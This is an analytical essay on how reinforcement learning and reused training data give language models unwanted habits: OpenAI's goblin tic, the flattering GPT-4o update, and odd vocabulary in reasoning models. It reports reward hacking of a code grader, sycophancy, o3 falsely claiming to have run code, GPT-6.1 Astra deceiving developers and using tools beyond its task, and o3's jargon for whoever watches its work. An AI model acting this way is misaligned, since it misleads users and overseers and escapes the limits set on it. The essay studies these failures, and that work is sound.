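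The comparison with OpenAI is loose in one important respect, because Zhao and colleagues taught their model to mention goblins by imitation, while OpenAI's model picked up the habit through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment, but on a more serious habit. They trained Qwen on programming problems with a grader that had a loophole. The model could define its own test function, and the grader accepted any function that ran without an error. They trained the model under a prompt describing an expert Python programmer, and it learned to use the loophole in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt. It also did so in 41.8% of answers with no system prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. So a habit rewarded under one prompt can spread to others through reinforcement learning. However, a programmer prompt is probably much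 closer to the default than a playful mentor prompt is. The obvious missing experiment is to use reinforcement learning to reward goblins under the Nerdy prompt, then count them under other prompts. A small model would be enough for a first attempt.

### How answers become training data

Transfer within a training run was only part of OpenAI's explanation. Developers often reuse a model's rollouts as example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and that gives a habit a second way to spread. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

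1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word appears more often in rollouts.
4. The developer uses some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the word.

In the fourth step, the goblin habit stops depending on the Nerdy prompt. A developer can limit a reward to one context, but an example answer teaches the model its wording in whatever context the example appears. If the developer uses an answer full of goblins as an example of ordinary conversation, the next model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation. OpenAI says the preference data used to train reward models can pass on a habit in the same way.

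Whether the loop makes a habit grow or only persist depends on how much reinforcement learning multiplies the habit's rate and what share of each new model's example answers come from its predecessor. As long as the word is rare, the habit keeps growing from model to model if the product of these two numbers is greater than one. As an invented example, suppose people would mention a goblin in 0.01% of answers, reinforcement learning triples the starting rate, and half of the example answers come from the predecessor while people write the rest. The first model ends up at 0.03%. The second starts at 0.02%, halfway between 0.03% and 0.01%, and ends at 0.06%. The third ends at about 0.11% and the fourth at 0.17%. If only a quarter of the examples come from the predecessor, the rate rises more and more slowly and levels off at 0.09%. OpenAI has published neither the real multiplier nor the real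 share.

A search for traces of the loop in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further searching added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search confirms that the data could have taught the habit, but some of the goblin examples must have been appropriate, in answers about folklore or games. The post also doesn't say how many of the examples came from earlier models, or how many of those came from Nerdy training. As andreea notes, readers can't tell from the post how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward or the reused data.

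Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* calls the passing of habits from one model to the next through training data "direct inertia", and cites experiments in which it survived filtering. In one, a model learned a favourable attitude towards some target from another model's answers, even after language models that had been told what to look for removed the answers expressing it. Forethought expects developers to overcome this inertia fairly easily when a behaviour is narrow and easy to notice, because they can write training data against it, and with more difficulty when it is a general attitude. The goblin habit is narrow and easy to notice, but the overfamiliar tone that started the investigation is harder to define, and the post does not return to it.

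### Repairs that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. For later training, it removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. Goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, soon dropped. This drop does not show that the model's underlying habit was gone, because retiring a personality removes a system prompt without changing the model's weights. Nerdy had produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions, so they would have fallen by about two-thirds even if the habit had not changed.

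GPT-5.5 provides better evidence about the weights. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it, but creature mentions still rose above GPT-5.4's level. The model had started training before the company found the cause. Employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins at once. The post also includes a drawing GPT-5.5 made when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for a unicorn made of text characters. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* remarks that it looks a lot more like a goblin. One drawing proves nothing, but a habit can appear in ways that a word count would miss.

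Retraining GPT-5.5 would have been slow and expensive, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Willison (2026) posted the wording on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction was to "never talk about goblins", or about other animals and creatures, unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions and is absent from the instructions for earlier models in the same file. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) suggests that OpenAI published the explanation because so many people were already talking about the creatures.

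The habit was still in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users who want the goblins back start Codex without the ban. Instructions like this ban do not always work completely. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to accept every harmful request, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, although the original model had accepted none. The effect of the goblin ban on GPT-5.5 is unknown, because OpenAI has not published counts with and without it. Suppressing a symptom also makes it less useful as a warning, even if the suppression works.

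Zhao and colleagues tested a way to keep a habit within its intended context during training. Their method takes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and also applies it to answers written without a system prompt. In the fine-tuning experiment with the helpful-assistant prompt, this cut Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% and left the rate at 61.0% under the training prompt. In the programming experiment, it reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under all four prompts while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. If OpenAI had used such a penalty when it trained Nerdy, ChatGPT might have kept a goblin-loving personality without the goblins spreading, though nobody has reported trying it on a model of that size.

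The first models trained entirely after the repairs should show how well the repairs worked. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study for the marketing company Graphite, dates the overuse of goblins to GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5, which implies that it ended with GPT-5.6. But the study gives no goblin count for any model. It compares 10,000 articles by people with 90,000 by nine language models on the same topics, and its published comparison of individual terms covers only those found in at least 250 articles. A model could use "goblin" many times as often as people do without the word reaching that threshold. Articles are also a poor place to look for a habit that people noticed in chat and in a coding tool. Even a clear fall would not show which repair caused it, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time.

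The study is more informative about habits in general. Druck found about 3,700 words and phrases that GPT-6 Astra overuses compared with people, slightly more than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of all the overused words and phrases found in the two models were common to both. Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. OpenAI may well have got rid of the goblins, but its models kept developing new verbal habits.

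### Why a scorer cannot see overuse

Each goblin may have been a reasonable choice in its own answer, and OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of the subject, defines a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly connected to what the situation calls for. It says that identifying one requires repeated observations, either across comparable contexts or within a long conversation. A reward signal that scores one answer at a time therefore cannot detect a tic.

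A little algebra shows why adjusting the score does not solve the problem. Let p be the share of answers that contain a goblin, and let b be the extra reward for including one. The average extra reward is then

b · p.

If b is positive, this keeps growing until every answer has a goblin in it. If b is negative, it is highest when there are none. Suppose readers enjoy an occasional goblin but tire of them, so that the value of each one falls as they become more common, from b to b − c·p. The average benefit to readers is

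(b − c · p) · p,

which is highest when p = b/(2c). With b = 1 and c = 10, the best share is 5%, and at 10% the goblins are already worthless. No fixed value of b can make the first expression peak at 5%, because its graph is a straight line. The penalty for drifting from the starting model can halt training at some intermediate share, but that share depends on β and on how common goblins were to begin with. Readers' patience doesn't come into it.

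To reward using a phrase the right amount, a developer would have to score answers in sets, for instance by lowering the score when a phrase appears more often across many answers than in human writing of the same kind. This works best for common phrases. A word that occurs once in 10,000 answers will usually be absent from a batch of 1,000, so there is nothing to penalise. Counting words in real traffic, as OpenAI did, works better for rare ones. If goblins went from 1 to 2.75 per 100,000 answers, a sample of 100,000 could easily show no difference, but ten million answers would contain about 275 goblins instead of the usual 100. Someone would still have to think of counting goblins, or compare the frequencies of all words at once.

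### "I will catch you steadily"

ChatGPT's Chinese stock phrase, "我会稳稳地接住你", is even easier to defend in a single answer than a mention of a goblin. In *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*, Wilkins quotes a smoother translation by the Wired journalist Zeyi Yang, "I'll hold you steadily through whatever comes". Chinese users saw the phrase so often that they began to draw ChatGPT as a giant airbag ready to break someone's fall.

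The phrase also appeared in conversations where it made no sense. index.vn's *ChatGPT's 'I will catch you' line unsettles millions of Chinese users* reports that Zeng Fanyu, a 20-year-old programmer in Chongqing, released a program called Jiezhu ("Catch") on April Fools' Day to make fun of the phrase. When he asked ChatGPT to write code for it, the chatbot told him that it would catch him. A scorer could in principle mark down that answer without seeing any others, because a request for code doesn't call for comfort. However, Zeng's project was about the phrase and may have prompted it. The thousands of conversations where the phrase fits are harder to score this way.

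OpenAI knows about the phrase, and in April 2026 it promoted a new image model with a picture of one of its researchers looking dismayed that the AI had learned it. But the company has not published a diagnosis like the one for the goblins, and the proposed causes are guesses. One is that the phrase comes from translating "I've got you", which is short and natural in English but may become longer and more awkward when a model carries it over into Chinese. In the Wired article *ChatGPT Has ‘Goblin’ Mania in the US*, Yang also considers chatbots' general tendency to flatter and soothe, which training on users' approval could strengthen.

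Some users say that Claude and DeepSeek use the phrase too. If they are right, a reward used only at OpenAI cannot fully explain it. Raters at the different companies may all prefer soothing language, or the other models may have learned the phrase from ChatGPT's answers on the web.

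## The flattering GPT-4o: a new reward signal that weakened an old one

A year before OpenAI traced the goblins to a single reward signal, it investigated a more serious habit and attributed it to several changes combined in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. By its account, each change looked like an improvement, but together they made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have.

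OpenAI writes that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first, shorter explanation, says that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

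### How good changes add up to a bad one

OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each update, it often tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The April update combined the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and newer data.

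OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A small invented example shows how a new signal can reverse the outcome while the old one stays the same. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The primary signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of w, the totals are

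frank: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w.

The frank answer leads by 0.2 − 0.4w, so it scores higher overall only when w is below 0.5. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the primary signal still scores the frank answer higher by the same margin as before.

Now suppose OpenAI had chosen a cautious weight of 0.25, which cuts the frank answer's lead from 0.20 to 0.10. Memory and fresher data are not rewards, but anything that makes flattery more likely has the same effect as adding some reward for it. Suppose each is equivalent to an extra reward of 0.06. The table shows the frank answer's lead for every combination of changes. It also shows how often the model would flatter if β was 0.05 and both answers were equally likely before reinforcement learning.

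| Changes included | Lead of the frank answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 2% |
| Memory or fresher data | 0.14 | 6% |
| Thumbs | 0.10 | 12% |
| Memory and fresher data | 0.08 | 17% |
| Thumbs and one of the others | 0.04 | 31% |
| All three | −0.02 | 60% |

The effects of the changes on the lead add up, so the changes don't have to interact in any complicated way. Every version except the last would pass a test that checks only which answer the model usually gives. A test that measured the lead, or counted flattering answers, would have shown the lead shrinking with the first change.

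The example also shows why it can be a mistake to ask which change was responsible, since each change does more damage when the others are present. Removing the thumbs signal from the full update would lower the share of flattering answers by 43 percentage points, and removing either of the other two changes would lower it by 29. These three reductions add up to 101 points, although the whole update raised the share by only 58.

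A new signal dilutes the old one even if it rewards frank and flattering answers equally on average. If the weights must add up to one, giving the new signal a weight of 0.25 cuts the frank answer's lead from 0.20 to 0.15. If the old signal instead keeps its weight of 1, and the new one varies independently and by the same amount within a group of rollouts, the standard deviation of the group's rewards rises by about 41%, so the same lead produces an advantage 29% smaller.

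OpenAI has not said which of these things happened. It published no weights and no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the goblin case, where OpenAI at least reported how the suspected reward had scored the answers.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, puts more emphasis on the new signal. He infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and he thinks it was probably too easy to over-optimise against. He also argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimises for the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, but the tendency makes sense because a model can become warmer by changing a few words, whereas giving better advice takes ability it may not have. Meta's chatbot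 also gained heart reactions while its helpfulness score fell.

Over-optimisation here could mean that the model learned to please the reward model but not real users, or that it pleased real users without doing them any good. The evidence favours the second explanation, because the users who tried the update before its launch seemed to like it. If so, a reward model that predicted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more accurately would not have helped.

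Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This is always the case with thumbs data, because users rate the answers to their own prompts. A hired rater has less reason to enjoy praise for a stranger's business plan.

### What the checks reported

OpenAI's checks on the update before launch included offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results "generally looked good", including those for behaviour. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

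OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm malicious users might do with the model's help. They also included questions about suicide and health. OpenAI had tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. A chatbot that encouraged a well-meaning user's bad idea could therefore be released.

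OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. These seemed to show that people liked the update. But the tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also one of the rewards in training, so a model that had learned to attract thumbs-up should be expected to do well on them. The tests also looked at side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but a user who enjoys being flattered may prefer the flattering answer and come back for more. A brief test also doesn't show what happens to someone who takes the chatbot's praise seriously for months. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

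The only warning came from experienced model designers, who talk to each new model before launch in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against the update's good scores. It decided to launch the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

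### Hunches against measurements

Lambert has some sympathy with the people who decided. He estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before such a release, and almost all of them looked good. AI researchers spend their careers raising measurable scores, so they tend to trust a number over a gut feeling. He writes that odd models are also common, and that finding what is wrong with one can be very hard. If the testers had also felt uneasy about most earlier updates, including harmless ones, OpenAI could learn little from their unease about this one. The company has not published how often that happened.

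OpenAI could also have delayed the launch for a few days to investigate the change in tone that testers had noticed. It could have given the old and new models the same hundred bad plans and counted how often each one praised them. Briefly delaying a routine update would have done little harm compared with releasing a faulty model to hundreds of millions of people.

Critics also objected to how OpenAI chose its tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the company's admission that it had no deployment test for sycophancy and hoped it would now write a test for every goal in its published rules. That would be a finite job and would have caught this failure, but it would miss faults the rules don't mention. Adding a test after each embarrassment would also cover only known faults. A rule about flattery, for example, would not have led anyone to count how often a model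 mentions goblins. To catch faults nobody has thought of, some critics wanted to give the expert testers something close to a veto, so that whoever wanted to launch would have to justify it.

Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in 2023, had a more fundamental objection to using ratings as a reward. He argued that training on user feedback in this way would inevitably lead to more such failures. A model that games a mathematics test produces answers that pass without being right, but one that games people's approval learns to manipulate them. Shear therefore wanted no reward signal to come from users.

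OpenAI did not go that far. It pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, so a developer who ignored these ratings would lose many reports of real errors. The company said it would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is probably better than counting immediate reactions, but a chatbot that flatters users can also keep them satisfied for a long time.

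A developer could keep user ratings out of training and use them only to check the finished model. This would preserve most of their value as an independent test. But a company that launches only the updates users rate highly still selects for approval, even without rewarding it. This pressure is weak because each yes-or-no launch decision supplies at most one bit of information, while reinforcement learning uses a separate score for every rollout.

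Lambert attributes the episode to errors in training and evaluation, though he reports that a surprising number of respected people in the field believed OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. People who work on model behaviour at the leading companies had told him that they were not trying to increase user retention. He adds that many employees use carefully written prompts or more advanced versions of the models, so they may not see what an average user sees. The published rules against sycophancy and the quick rollback also make a deliberate plan less likely. But a company can produce a flattering model without intending to. OpenAI went ahead with the release partly because users liked the model, and they may have liked it because it flattered them.

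OpenAI also promised users a choice of default personalities, since no single one could suit everybody. One of the personalities it later offered was Nerdy, whose reward led to the goblins.

### A promise to let behaviour block a launch

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or people's impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and invite some users to try certain models early.

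Later models still had some unwelcome habits despite the promise. Users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar in November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with an instruction to restrain its mentions of goblins. Neither case clearly broke the promise, since OpenAI had promised to weigh a model's behaviour before launch, not to block every model with an irritating habit.

By September 2026, OpenAI had made its checks on behaviour more formal. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment tests that a model must pass before employees may use it. These tests check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. In 2025 the company had described only checks before public release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on alignment, with sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users about code and handling a broken search tool. None of the chapter's section headings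 mentions sycophancy, though the card's separate tests on mental health may touch on it.

Passing such tests does not show how a model will behave elsewhere. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the UK's AI Security Institute found in its own simulations that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers. Both findings can be true, because the tasks differed and Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. A blocking test can stop only the behaviour that its tasks bring out, which was also the weakness of the 2025 tests.

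CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI had planned to release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex in October. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it was holding the model back. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

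*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that describes two kinds of problem with the model. It did not follow instructions closely enough, and it used outside tools and services for things beyond its task without asking permission. It was also more deceptive, hiding what it had or hadn't done. In 2025, a poor result on a deception test would mostly have been recorded as a measure of progress.

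Jain also said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A reward for finishing tasks could well produce both, if it outweighed whatever signal trained the model to stay within its instructions. That would resemble the GPT-4o case, with a reward for persistence in place of one for approval. This is only a guess, because OpenAI has not published a diagnosis of GPT-6.1 Astra's training.

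The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned release because of a model's behaviour, which is a change from April 2025. It does not test the harder half of the promise, which is to stop a model that scores well when expert testers think something is off. GPT-4o was such a model, but GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on the alignment tests themselves. No public case yet shows OpenAI keeping that half of the promise, and one might never become public, since a company has little reason to announce that it has delayed an update nobody was expecting.

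Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to hold the model back but that no private company should be making such decisions. OpenAI gave up a launch just before its annual developer conference, some users said they would switch to Anthropic, and competitors may be less careful. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Government assessors would still need suitable tests. With OpenAI's test results from April 2025, they would probably have approved the flattering GPT-4o, as OpenAI did, unless they had given weight to the testers' unease.

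OpenAI has since moved towards checking models earlier. On the day it confirmed the decision, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under this rule, a developer might have to explain how a new reward could affect the old ones before training on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and the company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

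Jackson reports that OpenAI intended to keep using the shelved model's base model for later versions of GPT-6 while working on the failings that had stopped the release. If GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, shares that base, running both models through the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed would show how much of the problem came from post-training and how much OpenAI fixed there.

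## Strange words and invented actions in reasoning models

GPT-4o's flattery probably came from rewards that responded to the tone of its answers. Reasoning models have developed quirks in training that scores the final result but not the wording. These models write out their working before they answer, and this text, also called chain of thought, can run to tens of thousands of tokens. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the working doesn't have to be in good English, or even in English.

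### Chinese in the working

In January 2025, users of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, noticed Chinese characters in its reasoning. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT's Algorithm 'Think' in Chinese?* quotes one user who had not used any Chinese in the conversation. Some commentators guessed that o1 had learned from a lot of Chinese text, and others guessed that Chinese expresses certain ideas in fewer tokens. Luca Soldaini, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, said that such observations were impossible to back up because the models were so opaque.

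The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a much fuller account of a similar case. For R1-Zero, one of the two reasoning models it describes, DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Simple rules gave one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the working and the answer between the required tags. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which DeepSeek attributes to the base model's training on several languages, especially those two.

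The training settings allowed the model's wording to change substantially. The penalty for drifting from the reference model had a weight of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. After the first 400 steps, the penalty therefore no longer measured how far the model had moved from the original base model, so small changes could add up over the rest of the 10,400-step run.

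DeepSeek began training R1, the model it intended for people to use, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then added a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning text that were in the target language. DeepSeek tested this reward by training a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. Consistency gradually fell without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

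The experiment puts a rough upper limit on how much the mixing helped. A rollout with 5% of its words in the wrong language loses 0.05 of the consistency reward. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, using that much Chinese increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. The small model kept to one language under the consistency reward, so mixing presumably didn't help that much. It may have helped a little, which would explain the loss in coding, but the consistency reward could also have caused that loss by diluting the signal for correct answers.

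Language mixing continued in later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research tested a near-final version of this coding model and found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script. This was about 34 times the rate for GPT-5 (0.016%), and a version of GPT-5.2 had a rate of 0.012%. The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, so a few such loops could account for much of the average. The figure comes from tests of deception and sabotage, and the rate in everyday coding may be different.

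### Disclaim, illusions, overshadow

The reasoning text of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, contained ordinary English words such as "disclaim", "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" in places where they made little sense. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent there as in ordinary web text. When a user gave o3 a string of these words and told it to work out what they meant, it tried ciphers and synonyms, then wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row, without ever mentioning that the words were its own.

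Similar gibberish from DeepSeek's R1 turned out to come mostly from how the model was hosted. A paper by the researcher Jozdien had reported that R1's reasoning was often illegible, with an average score of 4.3 from a language model that graded illegibility. The blogger nostalgebraist suspected that the company hosting the model was the cause. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, he reports running the same code with another host, on the same 100 difficult science questions with three attempts at each. The average score fell to 2.3, and the share of attempts scoring 7 or more fell from 20.3% to zero. Wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%, so the first host had probably set the model up badly. Jozdien found this convincing and accepted that the evidence did not support some of the paper's claims.

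Neither host is a perfect standard, because DeepSeek no longer serves R1 itself. But training cannot explain a difference between two hosts that are supposed to run the same weights. The language mixing in R1-Zero is better established, since DeepSeek observed it in its own training runs.

Users reported in 2025 that DeepSeek V3.1 put the Chinese character 极, meaning "extreme", into unrelated text, including computer code. Without a diagnosis, these reports remain anecdotal. Faulty training examples could have taught the model to write the character, but a fault in the system serving the model could also have produced it.

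### Actions that never happened

o3 also described things it had not done. The research organisation Transluce found that it claimed to have run code when it hadn't. Lambert discusses the finding in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, an article in his newsletter, as a new form of over-optimisation. OpenAI had trained o3 to use tools, and he suggests that the training rewarded successful tool calls but sometimes mistook a fake call for a real one. After a few such mistakes, the model would learn to keep faking them.

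Lambert also suspects that OpenAI made heavy use of language models as judges, in addition to mechanical checks of mathematics and code. A mechanical check of the final number gives the same score whether or not the answer claims that a program confirmed it, so it does not reward the claim. A judge that reads the whole answer may score it higher because the claim makes it seem careful. If the judge cannot see which programs ran, a false claim scores as well as a true one and takes less work.

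Imitation of people may explain some of these inventions better. o3 once implied to a user that it had needed a whole weekend to read some documents, although it had taken 36 seconds. A scorer would have no obvious reason to reward that claim. But a person given the same task could have said it truthfully, and a model trained on human writing can fill in such details as part of the role. Programmers also often write "I ran this and it works", which a model can imitate in the same way.

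Reward and imitation may both contribute. One could separate their effects by counting false claims at several points in training. If imitation is the cause, the claims should be present from the start. If a faulty reward is the cause, they should increase during training, especially those that impress a judge. Lambert notes a measurement that found more hallucination in o3 than in earlier models, which fits a faulty reward but could have other causes.

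Whatever the cause, invented actions should be easier to correct than invented facts. As Lambert points out, the system that runs a model's tools can always confirm whether an action happened, and a developer can build that check into training. Reports of GPT-6.1 Astra hiding what it had or hadn't done suggest that the problem remained unsolved in 2026.

### Drift, leftovers or shorthand

The odd vocabulary has at least four possible explanations. It could be random drift, with chance changes accumulating because the reward doesn't favour one wording over another. It could be left over from earlier in training, when the words appeared alongside correct answers and were reinforced with them. It could be useful shorthand that lets the model reason better or in fewer tokens. Or it could be a by-product of safety training, which comes later and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and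 follow its developer's rules.

| Explanation | When the words should spread | Effect of replacing them with plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Aimless drift | Gradually, in no consistent direction | None |
| Leftovers | While they accompany correct answers | Little or none |
| Useful shorthand | When they start to help | Lower accuracy or longer reasoning |
| Safety training | Only after it begins | Depends on what the words do |

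Drift can easily change which of two common wordings a model prefers. Suppose each training step moves the log-odds of one wording over another by 0.02, up or down at random. Random steps partly cancel, so the typical distance after n steps is 0.02 · √n. After 10,400 steps, the length of R1-Zero's run, the distance is about 2, enough to turn an even split into 88% against 12%.

Drift alone is a much less plausible explanation for "overshadow" becoming 60,000 times as common. That increase requires the log-odds to rise by about 11, which would typically take about 300,000 updates with random steps of 0.02. The steps would also be smaller for a word the model rarely writes, because few rollouts contain it for training to reinforce. Either something pushed the word's probability up more steadily, or the model's habit of repeating itself inflated the count.

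The idea that these strange words are useful shorthand has some support from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Lambert quotes him as saying that models stop reasoning in English when the reinforcement learning has gone well. Training can spread words that appear to be useful. In R1-Zero, "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Writing "wait" makes the model likely to reconsider what it has just written, which can help it catch mistakes. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, and longer reasoning leaves room for more "waits".

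In 2026, researchers argued in public over whether such training leads models towards a language that people cannot read. One side holds that most of the strangeness comes from how people write. DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a penalty on length, drops verbs and spaces as its reasoning goes on and shortens names. In puzzles about animals, it turns "Dog" into "Dg" and "Fish" into "Fs". These abbreviations use more tokens than the words they replace, since each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. This suggests that the model is probably imitating people's hurried notes rather than using a shorthand it worked out to save tokens.

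One piece of reasoning contained the Chinese misspelling 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, roughly "nor does one know". The final characters, 到 and 道, sound alike, and people who type Chinese by pronunciation easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't use a keyboard, so it presumably learned the mistake from text that people had typed.

The other side replies that nobody was predicting an entirely new language. A model can keep using English words and still become hard to follow if their meanings gradually change, much as they do in a person's private notes. They cite o3's reasoning from before its safety training, some of which appears in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026). These examples already contain phrases like "They can inspect vantage of conversation", and "Myself" in place of "I". But long loops of "disclaim" and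 "illusions" were far rarer at that stage than in the released model.

Given this timing, safety training cannot have started o3's odd vocabulary, but it probably caused most of the looping. That is surprising, because this training included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text, which one might expect to make the reasoning more readable. Figures from the released model, such as the one for "overshadow", are therefore a poor guide to what happens when training scores only the result.

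Some of the earlier vocabulary also seems to have had a use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" over the course of training. The model used them more and more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever might be checking its work. Aimless drift would be unlikely to move several words towards the same meaning. The model also used "Redwood", probably after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for various things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. In the tests they focused on, it used this word even more often than "OpenAI". The evaluation organisation METR noticed the same use of "Redwood" in GPT-5, so later models may have inherited some of the vocabulary.

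On this evidence, each explanation accounts for some of the cases. The foreign words mostly look like drift within a model that knows several languages, since DeepSeek could suppress them with little loss in performance. The long loops look like a by-product of safety training and are probably useless. "Watchers" and similar words seem more like jargon. It is still unclear whether "vantage", "parted" and the rest of o3's early vocabulary are drift or leftovers. OpenAI could test this as it did for goblins, by checking whether rollouts with these words earned higher scores while the words were spreading. It could also replace the words with plain English halfway through the model's reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether accuracy falls.

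Comparing companies doesn't settle whether unreadable reasoning is the normal result of this kind of training. Other companies' models usually reason in plainer English than o3, which suggests that something about OpenAI's training was unusual. But most developers don't disclose how much they train the reasoning text itself, and Anthropic's training sometimes scored it by accident. The difference between companies may also be shrinking. Belshaw writes in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are "seemingly inventing their own internal language", though this is one reader's impression, not a measurement.

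### Learning to think about the grader

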